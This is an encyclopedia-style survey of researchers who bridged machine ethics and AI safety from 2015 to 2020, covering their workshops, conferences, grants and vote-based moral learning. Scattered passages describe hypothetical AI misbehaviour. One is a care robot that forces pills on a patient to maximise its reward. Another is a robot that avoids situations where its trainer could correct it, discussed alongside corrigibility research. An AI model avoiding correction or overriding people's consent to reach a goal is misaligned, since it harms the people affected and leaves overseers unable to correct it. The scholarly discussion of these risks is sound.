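# Researchers who worked in both machine ethics and AI safety, 2015–2020

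## The two fields and the few people who worked in both

Machine ethics and AI safety are two areas of research on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems should behave. Machine ethicists try to give machines some ability to weigh moral considerations in their decisions. AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems, above all very capable ones, from causing serious unintended harm. The fields developed separately, and in the mid-2010s most people in one knew few people in the other. Between 2015 and 2020 a small number of computer scientists and philosophers worked in both. They connected the fields by organising conferences that people from both attended, working on a technical problem that arose in both (how to combine many people's preferences or moral judgments into one decision), and advising safety organisations.

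### One robot, two research programmes

The Hastings Center, a bioethics think tank, hosted three workshops for both fields. In their report on the workshops, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, Wallach, Gomes and colleagues describe a typical early problem of machine ethics, which is what a robot should do when it delivers drugs to a patient at home and the patient refuses to take them.

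For a machine ethicist, the robot faces a moral choice and needs a way to make it. It has to weigh the patient's right to decide against the patient's health, and the right answer depends on the facts, since a skipped vitamin tablet matters less than skipped insulin. Programmers can work from the top down, by writing duties into the software and ranking them (for example, the robot respects a refusal unless the missed dose endangers the patient's life, in which case it calls a nurse). They can also work from the bottom up, by having the system learn from examples of good conduct. If the designers can foresee every situation the robot will meet, they can settle the answers in advance, which Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach named "operational morality" in 2005. A robot in an unpredictable home also needs routines for working out moral decisions on the spot. Rules alone tend to fail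 in cases that programmers did not imagine, so many machine ethicists favour a hybrid of rules and learning.

An AI safety researcher looks first at the goal the engineers gave the robot. Suppose they reward it for every dose the patient swallows. A sufficiently capable robot might crush the pills into the patient's soup, or hold the patient down, because its goal penalizes neither. In an essay for the Hastings report, the philosopher Shannon Vallor gives a comic example of a robot barista that finds the fastest way to get coffee to customers is to throw it in their faces. Any goal that people write down leaves out most of what they care about, and these omissions can lead to more damage when a system is good at finding unexpected ways to reach its goal.

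Around 2015, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and others proposed a remedy called value alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. Their favoured technique was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. The care robot would observe nurses with many patients, detect that nurses put the tray down when a patient says no, and infer that people care about more than whether patients take their medicine.

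A machine ethicist and a safety researcher could build care robots that both accept a patient's refusal and call the nurse, yet disagree about what they had built. Vallor points out that a machine with well-aligned goals can be entirely amoral in its own reasoning, and a safety researcher need not object to that. Machine ethicists want the machine to reason morally, or at least to imitate moral reasoning successfully, and many of them hold that no other route to safe behaviour is reliable. The two fields also had different machines in mind. Many safety researchers wanted methods that would still work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with human-level ability across the board. Many machine ethicists doubted that AGI was coming and thought care robots were enough to worry about.

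Still, the border between the fields was blurred. Wallach and colleagues themselves describe value alignment as a bottom-up kind of machine ethics. In Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of biographies for a safety conference, Wallach's entry gives "friendly AI" as another name for machine ethics. The entry for Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician on the safety side, uses the same phrase for mathematical research that includes specifying safe goals. The number of people who worked in both fields therefore depends on where the line between them is drawn.

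### A book and a meeting

*Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right From Wrong*, by Wallach and Allen (2008; some references give 2009), is the landmark book in machine ethics. It surveyed a young field in which philosophers were asking whether a computer could apply the Ten Commandments, utilitarianism or Kant's categorical imperative. Wallach and Allen suggested that a system that learned good character traits, roughly as a child does, might be steadier than one that followed rules, but the machine learning of 2008 was nowhere near good enough to try this.

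The turning point for AI safety was a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, invited leading AI researchers from universities and companies, and some economists, lawyers and philosophers. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on jobs, when human-level AI might arrive, a possible "intelligence explosion", and law and ethics. Wallach, who was there, noticed that few machine ethicists had come.

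During the meeting the entrepreneur Elon Musk committed $10 million to research on AI safety. By July FLI had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000 of the money. FLI's later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the first round at $6.5 million and calls the programme the first peer-reviewed one of its kind.

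Some of this safety money paid for machine ethics. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, won a grant to build a system that makes moral judgments. Francesca Rossi, then at the University of Padova and president of the organization that runs a major international AI conference, won one for putting ethical principles into decisions that people and machines make together. Wallach received $180,000, under 3 per cent of the announced total, for the Hastings workshops. His grant was the one spent most directly on bringing researchers from the two fields together. By comparison, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's planned research centre on AI strategy received $1.5 million.

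AI ethics is a different field from machine ethics. It is the wider discussion that from about 2018 centred on fairness, accountability and transparency. At the same bedside, a researcher in AI ethics might ask whether the robot's speech software mishears refusals more often when the patient has a foreign accent, and whether anyone could explain the robot's actions to the family. These questions concern how people build and use a system, and they arise whether or not it can reason morally. Wallach and colleagues recall that algorithmic bias and transparency received little or no attention in Puerto Rico or at the first Hastings workshop, yet both had become central within two years. Sitting on a company's AI ethics board in 2019 is therefore poor evidence that someone worked on machine ethics.

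### Structural holes and brokers

Sociologists use the word broker for a person who connects groups that otherwise have few direct ties. The sociologist Ronald Burt calls the gap between such groups a structural hole. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), he starts from the observation that people attend mostly to their own group and come to think alike, so information moves easily within groups and poorly between them. He compares two imaginary people, Robert and James, who have seven contacts each. James's contacts all belong to one dense cluster, while Robert's come from three clusters and have no ties to one another. As a result, Robert hears about more things, hears about them earlier, and gets practice in explaining one group's ideas to another.

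Burt tested the idea on managers in a large American electronics company. Those whose contacts spanned structural holes had more than their share of high pay, good evaluations and promotions. They were also more likely to voice ideas, and senior managers were less likely to dismiss them. The finding may not carry over to academic fields, because the company rewarded people for building relations across the holes and a university department may not. Burt also warns against crediting the position itself: "Networks do not act, they are a context for action." Someone can have contacts in two groups for years without passing ideas between them.

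Brokerage can be as slight as a conference introduction or as substantial as a joint algorithm, and Burt distinguishes four levels of it. The lowest is making each group aware of the other's concerns, for instance by telling safety researchers that ethicists have long argued about patients who refuse medicine. The second is transferring a useful practice. For example, a safety laboratory could test its robot on the ethicists' collection of consent cases. The third is analogy. A broker might see that a robot that accepts a patient's refusal has something in common with a system that lets its operators switch it off, and that a solution for one could help with the other. The highest is synthesis, in which someone combines elements from both groups into something new, such as a robot that learns from nurses' behaviour but only within limits set by explicit moral rules.

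Burt's levels concern what passes through the broker. In 1989, the sociologists Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez instead classified brokers by the groups that the sender, broker and receiver belong to. According to *brokerage* (Butts 2024), a manual page for software that computes their measure, person *v* is a broker from *a* to *b* if *a* has a tie to *v*, *v* has a tie to *b*, and *a* has no direct tie to *b*. In the patterns for the five roles below, the letters stand for the groups of the sender, the broker and the receiver, in that order.

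- Coordinator (A → A → A): a safety researcher passes a colleague's draft to another safety researcher who does not know the author.
- Gatekeeper (A → B → B): a safety researcher reads the machine ethics literature and forwards to her own laboratory only the papers she thinks useful.
- Representative (A → A → B): a machine ethicist takes his colleagues' worries about refused medicine to a safety workshop.
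- Itinerant (A → B → A): a lawyer carries a question from one machine ethicist to another.
- Liaison (A → B → C): an officer of a bioethics institute, who works in neither field, introduces a machine ethicist to a safety researcher.

A person's score for a role is the number of ordered pairs that he or she connects in that way. If the machine ethicist and the safety researcher start writing to each other directly, the person who introduced them no longer counts as a broker between them, so a successful introduction can lower the broker's score.

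Raw scores also depend on group size. *A Weighted and Normalized Gould–Fernandez brokerage measure* (Zádor, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a group of three beside a group of ten. A member of the small group could represent her two colleagues to the ten outsiders, which makes 20 possible pairs, but she could act as coordinator for only two pairs. Members of a small field will therefore tend to look outward-facing in a raw count, whatever their habits. The paper corrects for this by dividing each score by its possible maximum.

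A harder problem is that Gould and Fernandez assumed groups that do not overlap, whereas the researchers discussed here belonged to two at once. Doctors who also do research are in a similar position. For *Clinician-Scientists in-and-between Research and Practice* (2020), de Groot, Baggen and colleagues interviewed 17 such doctors, all Dutch. All 17 acted as representatives, speaking for one group while in the other. Those who felt mainly like researchers typically acted as gatekeepers, and those who put neither identity first mostly acted as liaisons. De Groot and colleagues had to stretch the terms, since a liaison in the strict sense belongs to neither group. For someone who works in both fields, it makes more sense to assign a role to each episode than to the person. Rossi might represent machine ethics at a safety meeting in January and act as a gatekeeper for her own research group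 in March.

### Who passes the test

Researchers who held positions in both fields did not necessarily connect them, but they are a good place to start looking for people who did. A researcher can reasonably be counted as working in both if they had a substantive post, grant or publication in machine ethics and another in AI safety, both between 2015 and 2020. Attending a workshop is not enough. Work is classified by its content, whatever the researcher's department, and posts in the broader field of AI ethics do not count as machine ethics. A single project may count towards both fields if its stated aims cover both.

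The list of participants in the Hastings report is a useful sampling frame, because the organisers set out to bring together leading people from each field. The 50 participants range from machine ethicists such as Selmer Bringsjord, who programs moral logic into robots, to Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to align superintelligent AI. But the list favours people the organisers already knew or could find. It includes eight of the ten people in the table, all except the philosophers Huw Price of Cambridge and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong of Duke.

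| Person | Machine ethics | AI safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francesca Rossi, computer scientist | FLI grant on ethical principles in joint human–machine decisions (from 2015) | Scientific organising committee, Puerto Rico meeting (2015) | Qualifies |
| Vincent Conitzer, computer scientist | FLI grant on a system that makes moral judgments (from 2015) | The same grant, which also aims at safer advanced AI | Qualifies on one project |
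| Wendell Wallach, ethicist | Chair, technology and ethics research group, Yale (2015) | FLI grant for the Hastings workshops (2015–2018) | Qualifies through Hastings |
| Stuart Russell, computer scientist | Co-chair, Hastings workshops (2015–2018) | FLI grant on learning human preferences (from 2015) | Qualifies through Hastings |
| Bart Selman, computer scientist | Co-chair, Hastings workshops (2015–2018) | FLI grant on the feasibility of superhuman AI (from 2015) | Qualifies through Hastings |
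| Shannon Vallor, philosopher | Essay on machine ethics and value alignment (2018) | The same essay | Weak |
| Toby Walsh, computer scientist | Hastings workshop attendance only (2015–2018) | Open letter on autonomous weapons, with FLI (2015) | Weak |
| Andrew Critch, safety researcher | Hastings workshop attendance only (2015–2018) | Research scientist, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (2018) | Does not qualify |
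| Huw Price, philosopher | None confirmed | Co-founder, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (active 2015–2017) | Does not qualify |
| Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, philosopher | Work with Conitzer on moral AI (dates unconfirmed) | Part in Conitzer's FLI grant unconfirmed | Undecided |

Five of the ten qualify, but three of those five do so only because of a single project. Wallach worked mainly in machine ethics, while Russell and Selman came from mainstream AI research and had safety grants. Each of the three can be counted in the other field because they ran the Hastings workshops together. Wallach and colleagues date the first workshop to autumn 2015, but Wallach (2016) gives April 2016 in *Silo-Busting*, a set of slides on the project. Both dates fall within the 2015–2020 period. If convening a discussion of machine ethics is too little to count as working in it, Russell and Selman no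 longer qualify, and by the same reasoning Wallach no longer counts as having worked in AI safety.

The case for including Conitzer has the opposite weakness. His grant paid for research rather than meetings, but that one project is the evidence for his work in both fields. According to its summary, the project aimed to give AI systems a sense of rights, roles, promises and intentions, which is machine ethics by any definition. The summary also includes the hope that highly advanced systems will act ethically and so be "more robust and beneficial", FLI's own phrase for safety. A stricter test that required separate evidence for each field would exclude him.

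Rossi passes the test under either reading. Her grant covered both safety constraints and ethical principles, and she helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting. CERN's undated biographical note, *Rossi, Francesca*, lists her as a member of FLI's scientific advisory board. It also describes her as IBM's global leader for AI ethics, but that post does not count towards the test because it falls under AI ethics in the broad sense.

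The case for counting Vallor in both fields is weak because it rests on one essay. The essay covers both, with a careful account of how the two research programmes differ and where they could cooperate, but she wrote it as a summary of the workshop debates, and she has no separate safety post or grant. The case for Walsh is weak because the letter on autonomous weapons, which Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) credits to FLI's work with Russell, Walsh and others, concerned weapons policy. The Hastings group set autonomous weapons aside as a subject that other groups were handling, so the letter is only marginally about AI safety. Walsh's only connection to machine ethics is workshop attendance.

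Critch and Price both had established roles in AI safety, but neither has a confirmed post, grant or publication in machine ethics from these years. Critch also directed the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Price co-founded CSER in Cambridge and was among the speakers and panellists at the Future of Life Institute's second large conference, held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 (CSER 2017). It is unclear whether Sinnott-Armstrong worked on Conitzer's project, because the institute listed only principal investigators. Conitzer's summary mentions a team from computer science, philosophy and psychology but does not name its members. Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who worked with Conitzer at Duke, would fit that description. If he was on the team, he qualifies on the same terms as Conitzer.

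Others besides these ten worked in both fields. Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who also attended the Hastings workshops, won an FLI grant in 2015 to give planning software a set of social norms that it would not knowingly violate. Kaj Sotala won one to study whether deep learning systems could acquire moral concepts as people do. Both projects combine machine ethics with a safety aim, and both men would qualify under the rule that admits Conitzer.

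## How leaders of the AI societies built shared venues

Officers of a scientific society can bring machine ethicists and AI safety researchers together more easily than an individual researcher can. An individual can organise a workshop, as Wallach did with the Hastings Center, but first has to find money and persuade people to come. Society officers help to run conferences that researchers already attend and companies already sponsor, and they can add a new subject to the programme. Their endorsement also influences colleagues who would ignore a warning about superintelligent machines from someone they didn't know.

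The main AI society is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). From 2008 on, several of its past, present and future presidents used their standing to build shared venues for machine ethicists and safety researchers, though the first attempt included neither group.

### The panel of 2008–09

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman. Their panel of 25, mostly prominent AI researchers, conferred by email and phone for several months and then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

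Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, summarised the work of three subgroups, one of which examined popular fears. Most of its members doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They wanted AI scientists to explain to the public why such outcomes were unlikely, but they also saw value in research on verifying what complex systems might do. Some panellists wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely it was.

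A second subgroup looked at nearer-term problems, such as privacy, software that cannot explain its reasoning, and malware that learns about its victims. The third, on ethics and law, discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake in medicine or war, and how people might react to machines that fake emotions. Its members recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

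In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, a post on their blog about machine morality, Wallach and Allen (2009) noted that the list of attendees included nobody from the machine ethics community. The list also has no one from the small organisations that were then warning about superintelligence. AAAI's leaders had still discussed the subjects of both fields, with control and ethics in separate subgroups.

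The AAAI panel's study gave these subjects a place in the profession. The organisers of the 2009 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main conferences, gave the panel an hour in their programme (IJCAI, 2009). Horvitz (2014) traced the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term study of AI's effects on society, back to the panel.

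### A change of mood

Selman returned to the subject in January 2015 at FLI's meeting in Puerto Rico, where he spoke in the session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the earlier panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. He reported that five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently.

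Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work. For decades, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs assuming that something else would supply the perceptions. Selman said that Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, drove around "blind". Once systems could see and hear, researchers could apply fifty years of older techniques to the real world. He also pointed to deep learning, which had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data than researchers had in the 1980s, and to companies building engineering teams on a scale new to the field.

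He saw no agreement about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically and ban some of them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, such as face recognition. He suggested they agree instead on safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate module that monitors the system while it runs.

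In its winter 2015 issue, AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed FLI's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), whose signatories called for more research on making AI systems do what people want. They cited the 2008–09 panel as a precedent. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by press time. Stuart Russell's name came first, followed by those of AAAI's president, Thomas Dietterich, and then Horvitz, Selman and Francesca Rossi. Wallach and James Moor, another philosopher of machine ethics, also signed. The editors ran it among the letters, which did not amount to an endorsement by the society, but members new to the subject could now see who took it seriously.

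Dietterich went further that summer, when FLI awarded its first grants. He told Etopia News (2015) that AAAI welcomed the grants because promoting the responsible application of AI was one of its purposes. He had a personal interest, having won a grant himself for work on detecting and explaining anomalies, but his office also allowed him to speak for AAAI.

### Rossi and the other presidents

Most AAAI presidents who dealt with FLI did so as signatories, guests or grantees, but Rossi held a standing post there. Galef (2015) announced in *January 2015 Newsletter* that Rossi had joined FLI's scientific advisory board. She was then president of IJCAI, and the signature list in *AI Magazine* also names her as co-chair of AAAI's committee on the impact of AI and ethical issues. An undated profile in *Worth*, apparently from about 2016, lists her as serving on AAAI's executive council and FLI's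 board at the same time.

Francesca Rossi was general chair of AAAI's 2020 conference, according to the World Economic Forum, and was still on FLI's board as AAAI's president-elect, according to CERN. Her term as president ran from 2022 to 2024, so she did most of her work on shared venues before she led AAAI, as a councillor, committee chair and conference organiser.

The table compares her with other presidents who had some connection with FLI in 2015. It covers the open letter in *AI Magazine*, the Puerto Rico meeting and the first round of grants.

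| AAAI president | Term | Connection with FLI in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Mitchell | 2001–2003 | Speaker in Puerto Rico; signatory |
| Alan Mackworth | 2005–2007 | Signatory |
| Eric Horvitz | 2007–2009 | Puerto Rico organising committee; signatory |
| Henry Kautz | 2010–2012 | Signatory |
| Manuela Veloso | 2012–2014 | Grantee |
| Thomas Dietterich | 2014–2016 | Panellist in Puerto Rico; signatory; grantee |
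| Bart Selman | 2020–2022 | Puerto Rico organising committee and speaker; signatory; grantee |
| Francesca Rossi | 2022–2024 | Scientific advisory board; Puerto Rico organising committee and panellist; signatory; grantee |

Some of these connections required more commitment than others. Signing a letter takes a minute, and a researcher could accept a grant for technical work without caring about the funder's larger concerns. Veloso's project, for example, aimed to make robots' decisions more transparent, which many researchers wanted for reasons unrelated to those concerns. Horvitz, Selman and Rossi were all organisers of the meeting, which took more commitment.

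### Three workshops

AAAI's conference in Austin, Texas, included a workshop on AI and ethics on 25 January 2015, less than three weeks after the Puerto Rico meeting ended, which was too soon for the meeting to have led to it. The workshop's proceedings, as listed in dblp's *AAAI Workshop* (2015), have 14 papers. Judging by their titles, six are about machine ethics and five are about AI safety, including one by FLI's Max Tegmark on "friendly" AI. Toby Walsh edited the volume, so AAAI did not need one of its presidents to start the series.

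If Russell counts as working in machine ethics because he ran the Hastings workshops, then Walsh should too, because he edited a volume with papers from both fields.

One participant from Liverpool wrote an unusually full account of the day, *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (University of Liverpool, 2015). Two machine ethicists, Michael and Susan Anderson, discussed a patient at home who does not take prescribed medicine. They asked how serious the lapse must be before a machine should inform a health professional. They proposed that the machine and a board of ethicists each decide a series of cases, and that the machine use the ethicists' explanations to refine its understanding.

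The Liverpool researchers had a different design, in which an ethical layer filters a robot's options before it acts. It built on work by the roboticist Alan Winfield, whose robot could choose to collide with a person to stop them falling into a hole. The filter removed every option in which the robot avoided the person, because each ended with the person in the hole. The team then used model checking, a method for proving properties of software, to show that the filter removed the options the programmer meant it to remove. The layer resembles the monitoring module that Selman had suggested in Puerto Rico. Several listeners doubted that a separate layer would work in more complicated situations.

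Many of them preferred to give the machine a single utility function, which assigns a number to every option so that the machine can pick the highest. The Andersons' learning method suited such a design, but the Liverpool author noted a problem with it. Suppose a care robot has learned to put a high value on reporting every missed dose. Its trainer finds this too intrusive and makes it stay silent about a missed vitamin tablet. Silence scores lower than reporting under the robot's current utility function, so a robot that looks ahead could raise its expected score by avoiding situations in which the trainer can correct it.

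Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and two colleagues had a paper about this problem at the same workshop. Its title, "Corrigibility", is the safety researchers' word for a system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. In Burt's terms this was brokerage by analogy, because a researcher from the machine ethics side saw that AI safety researchers were also studying a difficulty with a care robot. It is unclear whether anyone built on the observation, but it came from an ordinary participant who had heard both talks, and a shared programme makes that more likely to happen.

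The second workshop took place in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016. Russell and Walsh were among its seven editors, according to dblp's *AAAI Workshop* (2016). This time FLI took part officially. The tentative schedule in Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) has "AI and Ethics" in the morning and "AI & Safety" in the afternoon. Tegmark and his colleague Richard Mallah were to open the afternoon by introducing the grants programme, and researchers with FLI grants would then describe their projects.

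The sessions were divided by funding as much as by subject. Vincent Conitzer's talk on building ethics into AI and Rossi's on safety constraints and ethical principles in collective decisions were two of the closest to machine ethics, but both were in the afternoon safety sessions. The safety researcher Jessica Taylor spoke in the morning about a way to limit how hard a system pursues its goal, in the same session as Benjamin Kuipers, who works on morality for robots.

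Some participants did not share FLI's concerns. Conn (2016), in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights*, thought that Walsh's talk on why a technological singularity may never happen was perhaps the most contested of the day. FLI also helped to pay for the University of Oxford's workshop *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* at the 2016 IJCAI conference. The organisers used the money for bursaries for people who could not otherwise have afforded to attend.

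AAAI held the *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* in San Francisco on 4 February 2017. It included talks on teaching ethics to AI practitioners and on AI systems that rebel against instructions. By then the series had outgrown the workshop format. AAAI limited its workshops that year to between 25 and 65 participants, and a workshop paper counts for little when a young researcher applies for a job.

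### A conference for everyone

A full conference needed the societies' backing. AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, jointly founded the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). They first held it in New Orleans in February 2018, alongside AAAI's main conference. Their call for papers covered "moral machine decision making" as well as value alignment, human-level AI and controlling AI. It also covered fairness, jobs and law.

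To accommodate different disciplines, the organisers let authors ask to print only a one-page abstract in the proceedings and keep the full paper for a journal. Computer scientists publish in conference proceedings, but philosophers and economists usually want a journal article, and some journals reject work already published elsewhere.

Four people chaired the programme, one for each main area. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised President Obama, covered employment, Gary Marchant of Arizona State University covered law, Huw Price covered philosophy and Rossi covered AI. The programme guide, AAAI/ACM (2018), lists Rossi and Conitzer on the steering committee and Russell, Selman, Vallor, Wallach and Walsh among the reviewers. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong wrote two of the papers with Conitzer and others. The sponsors included FLI and Critch's Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI),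 as well as IBM, DeepMind, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tulane University. Most people known to have worked in or close to both fields had some part in the event.

Price chaired both the philosophy programme and a session called "Machine Ethics", so he, like Walsh, would qualify if conveners were counted.

In each session, four speakers took ten minutes each and then joined a twenty-minute panel discussion. The session on value alignment took its name from AI safety, but much of its content was machine ethics. It included a paper by Ryan Carey on how a system that learns human preferences could still resist correction. The other three papers were about choosing norms by their moral value, combining preferences with ethical principles (Rossi was a co-author), and teaching robots social norms for moving among people. The machine ethics session opened with a paper by Daniel Estrada with "value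 alignment" in its title.

The conference sold out, with more than 300 registrations. Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei, who both had papers in the programme, reviewed it for AI Matters, the newsletter of ACM's AI group. In its *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018), they described lively discussions, but also papers on many different problems, "often with little connection to each other." The mixture reminded Kuipers of his first IJCAI, in 1973, when AI itself was young.

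The titles roughly show how much of the programme belonged to the two fields. In the table below, machine ethics includes titles about moral decisions by machines and norms for machines to follow. Safety includes value alignment, inverse reinforcement learning, control, accidents and races between AI developers. The 2018 row uses the 57 regular papers in dblp's *AIES 2018* (2018), although the programme guide lists about 60. The 2019 row uses the programme in AAAI/ACM's *The Second AAAI / ACM Annual Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2019).

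| Event | Machine ethics | Safety or value alignment | Fairness, bias or explanation | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI workshop, 2015 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| AIES 2018 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 30 | 57 |
| AIES 2019 | 9 | 4 | 27 | 29 | 69 |

Some of these papers could be classified differently. For example, a 2018 paper by Conitzer's group on aligning a kidney exchange with human values counts as value alignment because of its title, though it fits machine ethics just as well. Moving a few papers would not change the main result. Machine ethics and safety together had 11 papers in 2015, 15 in 2018 and 13 in 2019, while the programme grew almost fivefold, so their share fell from about four-fifths to about a fifth.

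Most of the growth between 2018 and 2019 came from research on fairness, bias and explanation, the subjects that were coming to define AI ethics. The session titles at the 2019 conference in Honolulu reflect this. There were sessions on algorithmic fairness, on norms and explanations, and on autonomy and lethality, but none called "machine ethics" or "value alignment". Machine ethicists could still meet safety researchers there. Anca Dragan of Berkeley gave an invited talk on how to specify an AI system's objectives, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield gave a presentation comparing AI alignment with incomplete legal contracts. But machine ethicists and safety researchers were now minorities at a conference mostly about other subjects.

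Two of the 2019 programme chairs, Conitzer for computer science and Vallor for philosophy, had already worked on questions from both fields. Hadfield was responsible for law and policy, and Andrew McAfee of MIT for the economy. The safety organisations FLI and BERI sponsored the conference again, but they were now two of ten sponsors, along with Google, Facebook, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation. Despite their support, the share of papers on safety fell from five of 57 to four of 69.

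### Two letters in spring 2023

The society leaders had found it easy to agree with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2015, when its open letter asked only for research. FLI's letter of March 2023 was more demanding. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, liability for harm and public money for safety research. FLI had collected 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

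Nineteen current, past and incoming presidents of AAAI published a letter of their own that spring. On its website, AAAI lists Rossi, then president, as the first signatory. The presidents described the benefits of AI at length before they turned to errors, bias, threats to privacy, misuse and effects on jobs. They did not mention a pause or discuss losing control of AI systems. They asked governments to fund academic research on large models, encourage risk assessment and regulate applications. They asked companies to give university researchers access to their models and share information about safety and fairness. They also urged AAAI's members to expand their work on safety and ethics, building on existing conferences and workshops, in effect proposing more of what they had been doing since 2015.

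A person could support both letters without contradiction, and Selman signed both. He is the only one of the 19 AAAI presidents in FLI's published sample of prominent signatories, although at least seven had signed the 2015 letter. Even Rossi, who had joined FLI's advisory board eight years earlier, is not in the sample.

FLI's sample includes Russell and Critch from AI safety, Kuipers and Winfield from machine ethics, and Price, Conitzer and Hadfield, who had all chaired parts of AIES, so the disagreement did not divide the two fields. The presidents may have been cautious because a society's leaders have to speak for members who disagree with one another. This may have influenced Rossi, who was in office, but it explains less about Mitchell, Mackworth and Kautz, whose terms had ended at least a decade earlier. They may have thought a pause unwise or impossible to enforce.

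Machine ethics had almost no place in either document, and neither group asked for machines that could reason about right and wrong. The FLI signatories wanted systems to be "aligned, trustworthy, and loyal", among other things, and the AAAI presidents wanted them to be safe, reliable and fair.

As AAAI president, Rossi also convened a panel on the future of AI research, as Horvitz had done in 2008. Horvitz's panellists discussed loss of control in one subgroup and ethics in another. The report of Rossi's panel, which AAAI published in 2025, covers ethics and safety in the same chapter.

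## Learning moral judgments from people and combining them by vote

Vincent Conitzer and Francesca Rossi both wanted machines to act on people's moral views, and both brought to these conferences the technical problem of what a machine should do when those views conflict. They took their methods from computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one decision.

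The approach suited machine ethics because it seemed to let designers avoid choosing a moral theory. A programmer who builds a moral theory into a care robot has to choose one, and philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on which is right. With social choice, the programmer can ask many people what the robot should do in particular cases and combine their answers. The designers then have to defend only the procedure, which people with different moral theories might all accept.

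Combining judgments by vote suited AI safety because inverse reinforcement learning, a method used for value alignment, models only one person in its basic form. Suppose one nurse takes a patient's tray away at the first refusal and another tries again ten minutes later. A robot that learns from both needs a rule for settling the difference, and so does any more capable system that serves more than one person.

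### A cycle of majorities

Combining views is difficult. Suppose a committee of three has to rank three patients, Ana, Ben and Chloe, for one available kidney. The nurse ranks them by time on the waiting list, the surgeon by the years of life a transplant would add, and the community member by number of dependent children.

| Committee member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
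| Surgeon | Ben | Chloe | Ana |
| Community member | Chloe | Ana | Ben |

Two of the three committee members prefer Ana to Ben, two prefer Ben to Chloe, and two prefer Chloe to Ana, so the committee has no consistent ranking even though each member does. Whoever gets the kidney, a majority would rather have given it to someone else. If the committee votes in two rounds, the order of the votes decides the result. Chloe wins if the first vote is between Ana and Ben, and Ana wins if it is between Ben and Chloe.

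In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking without cycles, and he set three further conditions. If everyone ranks Ana above Ben, the group should too. The group's order of Ana and Ben should depend only on how people rank those two, not on where they put Chloe. No member should be a dictator, whose ranking always becomes the group's. Arrow showed that no rule meets all the conditions. Majority votes on pairs can produce cycles. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, avoids cycles, but where people rank Chloe can change the group's order of Ana and Ben.

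Designers therefore have to give up one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem or collect more than rankings. For instance, they can ask how strongly people feel, which the theorem does not cover. But then someone has to decide whether a nurse and a surgeon who both answer "strongly" feel equally strongly.

### The Duke project

Conitzer's 2015 FLI grant was worth $200,000. His main partners at Duke included Sinnott-Armstrong and Jana Schaich Borg, who studies the psychology and neuroscience of moral judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong is the second author of a 2017 paper that the grant helped fund, so he counts as working in both fields by the same standard as Conitzer.

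Although the money came from a safety programme, Conitzer thought rogue AI would not be a real threat for a long time, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (2016). He wanted systems that could make the hard moral choices people already face.

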